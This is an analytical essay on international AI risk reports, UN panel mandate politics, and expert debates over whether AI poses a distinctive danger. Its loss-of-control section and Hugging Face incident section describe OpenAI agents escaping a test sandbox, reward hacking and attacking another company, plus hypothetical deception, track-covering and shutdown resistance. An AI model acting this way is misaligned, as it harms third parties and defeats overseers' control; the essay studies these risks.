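The AI reports contain some claims that experts dispute and others that governments might want left out. Experts disagree about whether AI systems could escape human control, but the claim doesn't embarrass any particular government. Few experts would dispute that most of the computing power for AI is in the United States and China, yet a delegate from either country might prefer a summary without the percentages. If the UN AI Panel had needed approval from a plenary like the one in Berlin, the percentages might well have been harder to keep than a cautious sentence about loss of control.

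### Drafting the UN AI Panel's mandate

States cannot edit the UN AI Panel's reports, but they negotiated the resolution that sets the reports' subject matter. The second, third and fourth revisions of the draft resolution show how the text changed before the General Assembly adopted it.

| | Second revision | Third revision (June 2025) | Fourth revision (July 2025) | Adopted text (August 2025) |
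|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of assessment | "Scientific" | "Evidence-based scientific" | No change | No change |
| Geographic balance | A criterion for selecting members | Also part of the description of the Panel | No change | No change |
| Military AI | "Non-military" describes only the earlier Global Digital Compact | The resolution "focuses on" the non-military domain | The Panel's activities are also "limited to" that domain | No change |
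| Nominations by states | To be given due consideration, with other nominations | No change | Not mentioned | To be given due consideration; other nominations not mentioned |
| Members of one nationality | No limit | At most two | No limit | At most two |
| Conflicts of interest | Candidates encouraged to disclose them | Candidates required to disclose them | No change | No change |

The UN General Assembly asked for "scientific assessments" in the second revision of its draft, then added the word "evidence-based" in the third and kept it. The word may have been meant to protect against political pressure or to discourage the Panel from speculating, but the drafts don't record who proposed it. The Panel's members later put "evidence-based assessment" in the subtitle of their preliminary report. Anyone who thinks a claim about future AI systems relies too much on extrapolation can appeal to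 that phrase. Still, the Panel has discussed the future. Its members wrote in July that loss of control becomes more likely as AI speeds up AI research, because systems that might eventually outsmart people are harder to control.

The same revision described the Panel as having "balanced geographic representation". Balance was already one of the criteria for selecting members, so the revision made it more prominent. The balance is by nationality, which may differ from the country where members work. For instance, the UN report lists Hoda Heidari under the Islamic Republic of Iran, while the UK government's first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 listed her at Carnegie Mellon University, in the United States. A panel can therefore include many nationalities and still have a number of members who share the outlook of a few research centres.

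States' control over nominations changed between drafts. The fourth revision of the UN General Assembly resolution dropped the reference to nominations from member states and the limit of two people per nationality. The adopted text restored both, but not the earlier mention of "other nominations". States are therefore the only nominators the resolution specifically mentions, although anyone could still apply through the open call.

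The Panel's mandate may also affect what it writes about. In the final resolution, the UN General Assembly stressed that the Panel's work will help improve *capacity-building*, meaning support for countries that lack the skills and equipment to develop or oversee AI. Of the eight cross-cutting findings in the preliminary report, three concern the concentration of AI in a few places or the gap between countries, and a fourth concerns the local conditions that make AI useful. Loss of control appears as one of nine points under the finding on AI agents. This emphasis fits the mandate, but it also fits the interests of a panel with many members from developing countries, so the mandate may not have caused it.

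States can also end the arrangement. The second revision provided only for a review of the Panel, but under the final text the Assembly may decide during its eighty-second session whether the Panel's terms of reference continue. That session opens in September 2027, a few months after the Panel is due to present its first comprehensive report.

### What the military limit leaves out

Negotiators tightened the limit on military subjects. In June 2025 they wrote that the resolution did not cover the development or use of AI for military purposes, which left some doubt about what the Panel could study. By July they had removed that doubt by applying the limit to the Panel's activities.

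The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI therefore does not address military applications or lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding to do so. The members also concluded that the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies falls outside their mandate "to the extent that" it concerns the military domain. The resolution does not mention chemical or biological weapons, so this is the members' own interpretation of the limit.

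The assessments do discuss misuse by people who are not acting for a state. According to the preliminary report, studies show that AI is reducing the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but researchers do not have a good understanding of how large the risk is. A terrorist group's use of AI to design a pathogen would fall within the Panel's subject, but a national weapons laboratory's use of the same AI system to design the same pathogen would not.

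The AI Safety Report's description of scope has no such clause, and Bengio and colleagues gave biological and chemical risks their own section in 2026. They reported there that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The difference may extend to cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues name "state-associated groups" among those who use AI in cyber operations. The UN AI Panel attributes documented AI-assisted attacks to "criminals and bad actors" in its executive summary, and its example of a future catastrophe involves "novice private actors". The members don't link this wording to the military limit, so any connection is an inference. They may have thought that amateurs with new abilities were the clearest illustration.

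The UN assessment covers only civilian AI, so the Panel could not report a danger from military AI even if experts were unanimous about it. Readers who compare AI with nuclear or biological weapons therefore cannot infer from this omission what the forty members think about military AI, or whether they agree.

### The vote on the members

The Assembly's power to appoint the members became controversial in February 2026, when it voted on the forty names. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

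Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also called the UN's selection of the members "nontransparent". The Secretary-General said two UN agencies and the UN's technology office had reviewed the candidates independently. The Associated Press does not quote her objecting to any scientific claim about AI, and the Panel had not yet published any such claim.

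The United States had not asked for a vote on the UN General Assembly resolution that founded the Panel six months earlier. Its vote in February did not affect who sat on the Panel. Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired professor at the University of Colorado, both took their seats despite their government's opposition.

An individual state has little control over the list. Ukraine abstained and objected to Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, but he was appointed with the others. A state that dislikes one candidate can withhold its support from the list, but this changes nothing unless many others do the same. States probably have more influence earlier, when they nominate people and the Secretary-General considers whom the Assembly will accept.

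### The United States and the AI Safety Report

The United States nominated Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce as an adviser for the 2025 AI Safety Report, but it nominated no one for the 2026 edition. The UK government listed 30 nominating countries in the 2025 edition, and all except the United States appear again in 2026. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the report.

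The writers finished the 2025 edition in December 2024, before the US administration changed. The new administration has opposed international control of AI more generally. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States therefore probably withdrew because of its general policy and not because of a particular passage, but the dates and speeches don't prove this.

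The withdrawal probably had little effect on the wording, since nominees could only advise, and American researchers and companies still took part. But the report lost a connection to the government of the country where most leading AI companies are based. Officials there may find it easier to disregard an assessment they had no part in.

Some of the 2025 nominees were serving officials, including people from ministries in Kenya, Nigeria and Türkiye, while others were academics, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. India nominated Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist who now sits on the UN AI Panel in a personal capacity. Moving from one body to the other changed his formal relation to his government, though presumably not his views on AI. Both bodies rely on such distinctions when they describe their experts as independent.

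### Possible traces in the UN text

Governments did not approve the Panel's report, so any influence they had on the wording would have to be indirect. Members might avoid a phrase because they expect a government to object, or UN staff might apply the organisation's usual conventions. Either could explain some passages in the preliminary report, but the links to state sensitivities below are all inferences, and each passage has at least one other plausible explanation.

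The clearest possible example is the location given for Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI places it in "East Asia". China regards Taiwan as part of its territory, and Taiwan is not a member of the UN, so any more exact description would take a side or require an official formula. But the same sentence places ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, in "Europe", so the panel may just have preferred regions, although it did place NVIDIA in the United States.

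A map in the report shows how much AI data and how many models exist for the main native languages of each country. A note below it covers the boundary between Sudan and South Sudan, the status of Jammu and Kashmir, and the dispute between Argentina and the United Kingdom over the Falkland Islands (Malvinas), none of which relates to language data. The UN routinely prints such notes under its maps, and part of the Falklands sentence appears twice, which suggests it was pasted in hurriedly. The note is good evidence that the report passed through a UN publishing process, but it does little to show that a government influenced the findings.

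The box on elections describes several incidents without naming the countries. In one, voters received calls in which a cloned voice of "a sitting Head of State" urged them not to vote in a primary. The calls imitated Joe Biden before the New Hampshire primary of January 2024. Another incident, involving fake audio of an opposition figure before a parliamentary election, matches a well-known case in Slovakia in 2023. The members name Romania, whose constitutional court annulled a presidential election, only in a footnote. They may have wanted to avoid offending states, but they also note that experts contest the role of AI in some of these cases and that the Romanian one is still in legal dispute, which would be a reason for caution in any publication.

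Elsewhere in the report, in a passage on open models, the members name GigaChat and YandexGPT from the Russian Federation but mention projects in India, Japan and South Korea without naming them. Their list of forums for developers and governments to talk to each other includes Russia's AI Journey Conference and the International AI Alliance Network, which grew out of a Russian initiative. It also includes a Chinese conference and the summits that began at Bletchley. Nothing in the report shows that Russia asked for the references. An assessment with balanced geographic representation might be expected to include examples from many regions, and members tend to know the work of their own region best.

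As host, the UN may have had some influence on the report. The members start from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum" for risks that cross borders on this scale, and they call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuing dialogue with AI developers. The United States disputes that premise. The premise concerns politics more than science, and it is one of the places where the report comes closest to recommending something.

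In these examples, the possible influence is on names, places and institutions. The members still state that TSMC has at least 80% of its market, the relevant fact for anyone worried about a fragile supply chain. None of the passages weakens a statement about how dangerous AI is.

### Evidence of independence

The members serve in a personal capacity, and they state in their disclaimer that they had full discretion over the content. The content itself is better evidence of their independence, since a disclaimer cannot establish that nobody applied pressure. Several passages are uncomfortable for governments. They report a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably, and they warn that states have growing incentives to use media control to shape what the models produce. They also describe how AI lets governments and businesses monitor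 whole populations, and mention the "coercive power" of withdrawing computing resources from countries that depend on them.

The members name the United States and China in their figures on computing power, but they do not name any of the 37 countries in the passage on media control. A suspicious reader might attribute this to diplomacy, but the kind of evidence could equally explain it, since a share of computing power has to be attributed to someone, while the study on media control describes a general pattern.

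In the July briefing, Ressa said that national differences had not been the hardest part and called this the most surprising thing she had learned on the Panel, according to UN Transcripts. Her remark supports the view that states mattered little at this stage. As co-chair, she had a reason to present the members as united, but her account does fit the Panel's procedure.

In the same briefing she called the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because the members do not prescribe policy. Experts who want their work to be usable in all three capitals have a reason to choose inoffensive wording without being asked. The Assembly's power to discontinue the Panel may strengthen that reason. Wording chosen this way is hard for outsiders to detect, because there is no deleted figure or rejected draft to compare with the published text. No member has publicly said they softened a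 finding to please a state.

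## What it means to call AI a distinctive kind of danger

Experts who argue about whether AI is a distinctive kind of danger, one that differs in kind from the dangers of earlier technologies, are often arguing about different claims. An economist may be thinking of how quickly companies adopt AI, and a computer scientist of whether an AI system would let its operators switch it off. The phrase has at least four readings:

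- (a) *Speed and concentration*: AI spreads faster than earlier technologies did, and fewer companies and countries control it.
- (b) *Harm from the system itself*: an AI system can do damage by acting against its operators' intentions, even when nobody misuses it and no part has broken.
- (c) *Irreversibility*: the worst outcome is one from which humanity could not recover, up to extinction.
- (d) *Inadequate institutions*: the laws, regulators and remedies that dealt with earlier technologies will not be enough.

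People can accept any of these and reject the others. Someone who fears a monopoly over AI may think extinction is science fiction, and someone who thinks extinction is possible may expect ordinary regulation to prevent it.

### Observation, forecast, concept and value

Whether AI is spreading unusually fast is mostly a matter of observation, but the answer depends on what observers count. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the 2026 AI Safety Report, discuss this problem in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most people used AI so rarely that it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, and a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot. Measured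 by intensity of use, AI may have spread more slowly than the PC. These figures are two years old, and comparable current figures for hours of use would settle much of the argument.

The claim about harm from the system itself combines an observation with a forecast. Present systems sometimes do things their developers did not intend, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deceptive behaviour in leading models. Experts disagree about whether such behaviour will become more dangerous as systems improve. They could change their minds if tests under realistic security showed misbehaviour becoming rarer or more common in more capable systems. There is also a conceptual dispute, which no test will settle, about whether words such as "intention" and "rogue" fit software at all.

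The claim that harm from AI would be irreversible is a forecast that nobody can check by waiting for the outcome. The evidence has to be indirect, such as whether AI systems can improve their successors without human help or resist being shut down outside staged experiments. How much weight the risk deserves also depends on values, since some people count only the lives that extinction would end, while others also count the generations who would never be born. Two experts who both put the probability of extinction at 1% could therefore disagree about whether the risk belongs on the first page of a report.

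Predicting whether institutions will cope requires judgments about politics more than about computers. Relevant evidence would include how quickly regulators respond to incidents and the balance between attackers and defenders who use the same AI tools. But people also disagree on a question of value, which is how much freedom a state may restrict to prevent a harm that has not happened yet.

### Four technologies for comparison

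| | Electricity | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Financial markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and concentration | Slow to spread | Concentrated, but slow to spread | Few people have the skills, but a released pathogen spreads by itself | Shocks spread fast, and a few large firms dominate |
| Harm from the system itself | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Irreversible worst outcome | No | Possibly | Possibly | No |
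| Inadequate institutions | Only at first | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. Electricity also killed people through shocks and fires, but wiring codes and inspectors gradually reduced the danger.

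Nuclear weapons have, or may have, two of the four features. A large nuclear war might do damage from which civilisation would not recover, and governments decided that ordinary arms policy was inadequate, so they created a treaty and an inspection agency to limit the spread of the weapons. Only nine states have them. A warhead can go off by accident, but it does not choose a means of attack that its operators never considered.

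An engineered pathogen is closer to AI in this respect. Once released, it reproduces and mutates regardless of what its makers want, and it could spread back to the attackers' own country. It can evolve to escape a vaccine but cannot plan to do so. States banned biological weapons in a 1972 convention, but the convention has no inspectors, so the existing institutions are at best partly adequate.

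Automated systems in financial markets can behave in ways that none of their operators intended. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in well under an hour. Automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. The harm was recoverable, and even the much worse crisis of 2008 did not threaten humanity's survival.

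Each feature therefore has at least a partial precedent, but none of the four technologies clearly combines harm from the system's own conduct with an irreversible outcome. Arguments from combinations need care, because any technology looks unique if one lists enough of its features. This combination would matter, though, because it would defeat two familiar remedies. Governments can deter the people who control a warhead, and an exchange can stop trading and start again the next morning. Neither remedy would work against a system that nobody controlled and that caused irreversible harm. This argument applies to AI only if AI has both features.

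### The argument of Bengio and Hinton

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton argue that AI could have both. With 23 co-authors, they set out the case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which appeared in *Science* in 2024. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Companies are building AI systems that act and pursue goals autonomously, because such systems are more useful than those that only answer questions.
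2. Nobody knows how to give a system the intended goals reliably. Training rewards behaviour that looks right to the people or programs that score it, which may differ from behaviour that is right.
3. A system with unintended goals could pursue them better if it had more resources and nobody interrupted it. It could therefore deceive people, gain influence, or copy itself to other computers.
4. If the system were better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, people might be unable to stop it, and they might not get another attempt.

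Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues warn that the result could be an irreversible loss of control and, at worst, human extinction. They argue that a competent system with the wrong goal could cause this without being conscious or malicious.

In interviews, Hinton has added that there are very few examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He has also pointed out that copies of a model can share what each learns, which people cannot do with their brains.

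Experiments support the second step and, to some extent, the third. The fourth depends mainly on extrapolation, because no existing system is better than people at all the relevant skills. A critic can therefore accept that AI systems pursue unintended goals and still doubt that they could ever do irreversible damage.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor are critics of this kind. They call AI "normal" because they think people can and should remain in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't mean harmless or unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

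Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is about the link between an AI system's capability and its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They expect AI systems to become steadily more capable. Greater capability might give the systems more power, and enough power might lead to a loss of control. People who expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) tend to doubt that anyone can stop capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on *alignment*, the problem of making a system's behaviour fit human intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the systems from gaining that power.

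They think ordinary organisations already do much of this. Before a company lets an AI system make important decisions, the system has to perform reliably in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Audits, monitoring and limits on access provide further protection, and developers can examine the inside of a model, which they cannot do with a human suspect.

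Deception is the hardest case for this argument. A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass every early test, so a good record would be weak evidence of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem and expect advances in AI to improve its detection as well. That may be right, but it is a forecast too, and it assumes that companies will wait for test results when their competitors do not.

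Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help to establish this. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty lies mostly in how events will unfold, and compare it to the asteroid YR4. When astronomers gave YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, the true chance was already either 0% or 100%, and further measurements could show which. By the same logic, research could also show that the risk from misaligned AI is high, so calling it speculative is a reason to investigate it and doesn't mean it is small.

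*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, develops Narayanan and Kapoor's case against exceptional treatment further, in reply to the American journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts much of what they say about jobs but argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee, and that this could justify governments stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who would not themselves cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

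They argue that such restrictions worked tolerably for nuclear weapons because these need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The main techniques for building AI are public, and in their estimate competitors can match the leading systems within months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to control more and more research. They instead recommend *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as better security for hospitals and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Resilience is less convincing against irreversible harm, because nobody can recover from extinction, although stronger defences would make some routes to it more difficult.

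Others see AI as more of a break with the past. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons and the internet, both of which began inside government. Private companies lead AI development, which complicates regulation. The risks also emerge from interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure, so rules written for one technology or one type of actor may not cover them.

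Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay excludes military AI, as does the mandate the General Assembly gave the UN AI Panel. They argue that accidents with civilian AI should be compared to nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons, but there was no equivalent race for nuclear power because a country with poor safety bore most of the consequences itself.

### The exchange with the authors of *AI 2027*

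Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025, the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at nearly everything. The two groups spent much of the year debating each other.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, identified *recursive self-improvement* as the largest disagreement. In this process, AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. The group expected it to begin within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that arguments about what AI could not do would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles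 to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system. A better design does not give a model access to hospital records or lead a legislature to change the law.

By November the two sides had found a surprising amount of agreement, which they set out in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They defined *strong AGI* (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well, and faster and cheaper. Both sides thought AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, but that it would not be normal if strong AGI were developed and deployed within the next decade. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that evaluations often fail to detect misaligned behaviour, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

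These concessions narrow the dispute considerably. Both sides accept that a system may act against its operators' intentions. They differ on three further points:

- The authors of *AI 2027* think that automated research inside AI companies could produce strong AGI fairly soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think that it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace.
- Both sides see a gap between AI systems' scores on standard tests and their usefulness in practice, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the gap is much larger.
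- Narayanan and Kapoor expect methods of control other than alignment to keep working. The authors of *AI 2027* expect those methods to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

None of the three disagreements is about values, so evidence could in principle change both groups' minds. High test scores will not, because both sides already said in *Asterisk* that AI might saturate most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. Self-improvement would be more informative, since Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve it. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, and their view will look weaker if those years pass without it.

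A government or panel cannot easily compromise between treating AI as a normal technology and preparing for superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that open release of AI models may strengthen defences if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. Restricting AI to a few companies might contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected that experts would not reach a consensus on AI risks, because the two camps differ in worldview and in what they accept as evidence.

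### Critics who see a distraction

Some critics object to the question itself. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues replied that talk of powerful future minds diverts attention from harms that are already happening, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data to train models, and the concentration of power. The strongest form of the objection, which depends little on predicting the future, is that politicians have limited time and that a company warning of its own product's terrifying abilities is also advertising them.

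FAS's *Converging Risks* calls a related view the "mirage" perspective. People who hold it consider AI overhyped and worry about fraud, wasted investment, premature deployment and distracted policymakers.

Whether warnings about extinction from AI distract people from its immediate harms is partly an empirical question. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is fairly good evidence about the public, but it doesn't show how legislators use their time or where foundations send their grants, which is what many of the critics care about.

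These critics agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on some points but not all. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is normal technology, inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power matter much more than catastrophic risks. But a legal review in Jotwell points out that their case against exceptional measures does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Many critics of present harms also accept one of the four readings, because the concentration of AI in a few companies is among their main complaints.

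### What AI researchers say in surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey on extreme outcomes. Its 2,778 respondents, surveyed in 2023, had all published in leading AI venues. Some were asked what probability they put on future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. The median was also 5% for a version limited to the next 100 years, and 10% for a version about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control future advanced AI systems.

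The last result is odd because extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Different participants answered each version, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the wording evidently affected the answers. Grace and colleagues found a larger effect of this kind elsewhere in the survey. Participants gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automated only by 2116.

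The participants' disagreement may be more informative than the medians. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. So participants would broadly support a claim that extinction is possible, but not a claim that it is likely.

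The survey invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly 14% responded, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined, objecting that many questions were written from the perspective of people who believe in existential risk. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey would overstate researchers' concern, although those who were too busy to reply or tired of the subject may hold any opinion.

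Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection to such numbers. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but AI catastrophes have no comparable record and no precise model. Skill at building AI also need not make someone good at forecasting its effects. The survey is better evidence of what researchers believe than of how likely extinction is. It is also dated. Katja Grace, who leads the project, mentions a further round in 2024 in AI Impacts' FAQ on the survey's methodology, but even that round came well before the incident that now dominates the debate.

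### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to score well on a cybersecurity test, and they first had to escape the isolated environment where the test was run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the main cause was a highly capable, unreleased research model and that the agents were operating under reduced safeguards. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 agents were involved and roughly 700 took part in the attack.

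This incident is a clear example for people who fear harm from the AI system itself. No outsider directed the agents, and OpenAI did not want them to attack another company. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI agent system designing and successfully carrying out such an attack. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asked what a smarter system with the same narrow goal would have done. It might have covered its tracks, or resisted a shutdown that would have kept it from getting a good score.

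Somebody who regards AI as normal technology can see the same facts as a failure of safety engineering. OpenAI had told the agents to find ways of breaking into systems and had lowered their safeguards. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that researchers considered the intrusion noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. A later article, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), reported that OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. On this reading, ordinary safety measures would have worked if the company had applied them.

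Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier claims fit the incident less well. They argued that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but here an unreleased model harmed another company during development. They also expected that agents trained to maximise a single, badly specified objective would be more likely to be ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. OpenAI attributed the behaviour partly to *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, but these agents were effective enough to break into a company. One incident doesn't refute a theory about decades of technological change, but it counts against these two claims.

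Critics of the industry dispute the language more than the events. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that words like "rogue" hide the decisions of OpenAI's management and could weaken the investigations. Olson makes a similar complaint about a popular account by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who described the agents as civilisations whose members sacrificed themselves. In *Dwarkesh Patel's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account dangerously misleading but accepted that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things". An AI system can act against its operators' intentions without having feelings, and the operators can still be to blame.

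In Hindustan Times' *'Primarily a PR story'*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, went further and called the affair primarily a public-relations story. He was responding to OpenAI's first announcement, which stressed its models' advanced abilities. His explanation fits the August report less well, since OpenAI admitted there that it had missed warnings, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own account. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the legal scholar Klonick (2026) argued that the danger was that self-serving hype would lead regulators to the wrong fixes.

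The incident provides little evidence about irreversibility, because OpenAI regained control. Samuel Hammond, whom Astral Codex Ten cites, distinguishes an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, from a truly rogue one that has left its servers and is working to evade human control. Experts were already divided before July over whether the first makes the second more likely.

The evidence on institutions is mixed. Existing bodies did act, but only after the attack. By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. Constantin reported that European rules may not cover the model at all. A lawyer could describe this as a gap that a routine amendment would close, or as proof that legislators are too slow for AI.

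### Why speed and concentration are easier to agree on

Members of a mixed panel can check figures on concentration without first agreeing on a theory of AI, and people with opposite fears can use the same figures. Bengio can take concentration as a reason to worry about who will control very powerful systems, Narayanan and Kapoor as a reason to support competition, and Gebru as a description of present injustice. The speed of adoption is harder to agree on, as the comparison with the PC shows, but members can usually accept a sentence that specifies what was measured.

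To call the danger irreversible, members must accept a chain of claims about systems that do not yet exist. A member who was 80% confident of each of the four steps in Bengio and Hinton's argument, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% confident of the conclusion. A colleague who was 95% confident of three steps and 10% confident of the fourth should be about 9% confident. The two could agree on most of the evidence and still reject each other's wording.

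Two members who both put the chance of extinction at 5% may still disagree about whether to report it. One may find the number appalling and want it in the summary, while the other may think it too poorly founded to print. More data could bring members' estimates closer together, but it would not settle how much weight a report should give to a small and uncertain chance of extinction.

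## What the AI reports say about distinctiveness

Of the four international reports on AI since 2024, only the UN AI Panel's report directly addresses how AI differs from earlier technologies. The AI Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how people can reduce them. Its statements on distinctiveness appear in passages about other subjects, such as adoption rates and laboratory tests.

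The table below groups short passages from four reports according to the four readings of "distinctive danger". The reports are the interim report and the first full edition, which the UK government published in May 2024 and January 2025, the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues, and the July 2026 report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The 2025 wording on loss of control is as quoted in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda.

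A claim counts as asserted if the writers make it themselves, and as hedged if they weaken it with a word such as "potential" or "likely". It counts as disputed if they attribute it to some experts and note that others disagree, or if they call it contentious or hypothetical.

| Reading | Interim report (2024) | First full edition (2025) | 2026 edition | UN report (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and concentration | Asserted: "concentrated in a few Western countries and China" | Asserted, of capabilities: "have increased rapidly in recent years" | Speed asserted: "faster than previous technologies like the personal computer". Concentration absent as a topic | Asserted: "the first to compress adoption from decades into months" |
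| Harm from the system itself | Unintended behaviour asserted: "AI systems can 'game' their objectives". Loss of control disputed: "highly contentious" | Loss of control disputed: opinion "varies greatly" | Unintended behaviour asserted: "conflict with the intentions of developers and users". Loss of control disputed: opinion "varies greatly" | Asserted: risk of losing control "grows significantly" |
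| Irreversibility | Disputed: "these scenarios remain hypothetical" | Disputed: "high potential severity" | Disputed: "marginalisation or extinction of humanity" | Hedged: "mistakes are not always reversible". Extinction absent |
| Inadequate institutions | Hedged: "potential disparity" between technical progress and regulation | Hedged: policymakers "will often" decide without much evidence | Hedged: safeguards "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents" | Asserted: existing institutions "do not fit agentic AI systems" |

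All the disputed passages are from the AI Safety Report. The members of the UN AI Panel say that documenting disagreement is part of their mandate, but they never mention in their report that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

### Speed and concentration

The 2024 interim report describes market concentration as a risk to whole societies, because if banks or hospitals everywhere relied on a few AI systems, one bug could disrupt them all at once. The first full edition had sections on market concentration and on the gap between countries in AI research. The 2026 edition has neither, because Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to emerging risks. In his foreword to that edition, India's minister for electronics still lists "concentration of power" among the report's subjects.

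One of the least disputed claims about AI was therefore cut, while loss of control, one of the most disputed, kept a section of about eight pages. Writers who mainly wanted to avoid contested claims would have kept the first and cut the second.

Bengio and colleagues describe the speed of AI adoption in three ways. Their boldest wording is in the list of key developments at the front, the part a busy official is most likely to read, where they write that AI has spread "faster than previous technologies like the personal computer". In the introduction, they write that it has spread "faster than many previous technologies in some places". Below the chart that compares AI with the PC and the internet, they limit the finding to the United States. The chart shows the share of working-age adults who reported using each technology at comparable points after its first mass-market product, but not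 how much they used it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about hours of use still stands.

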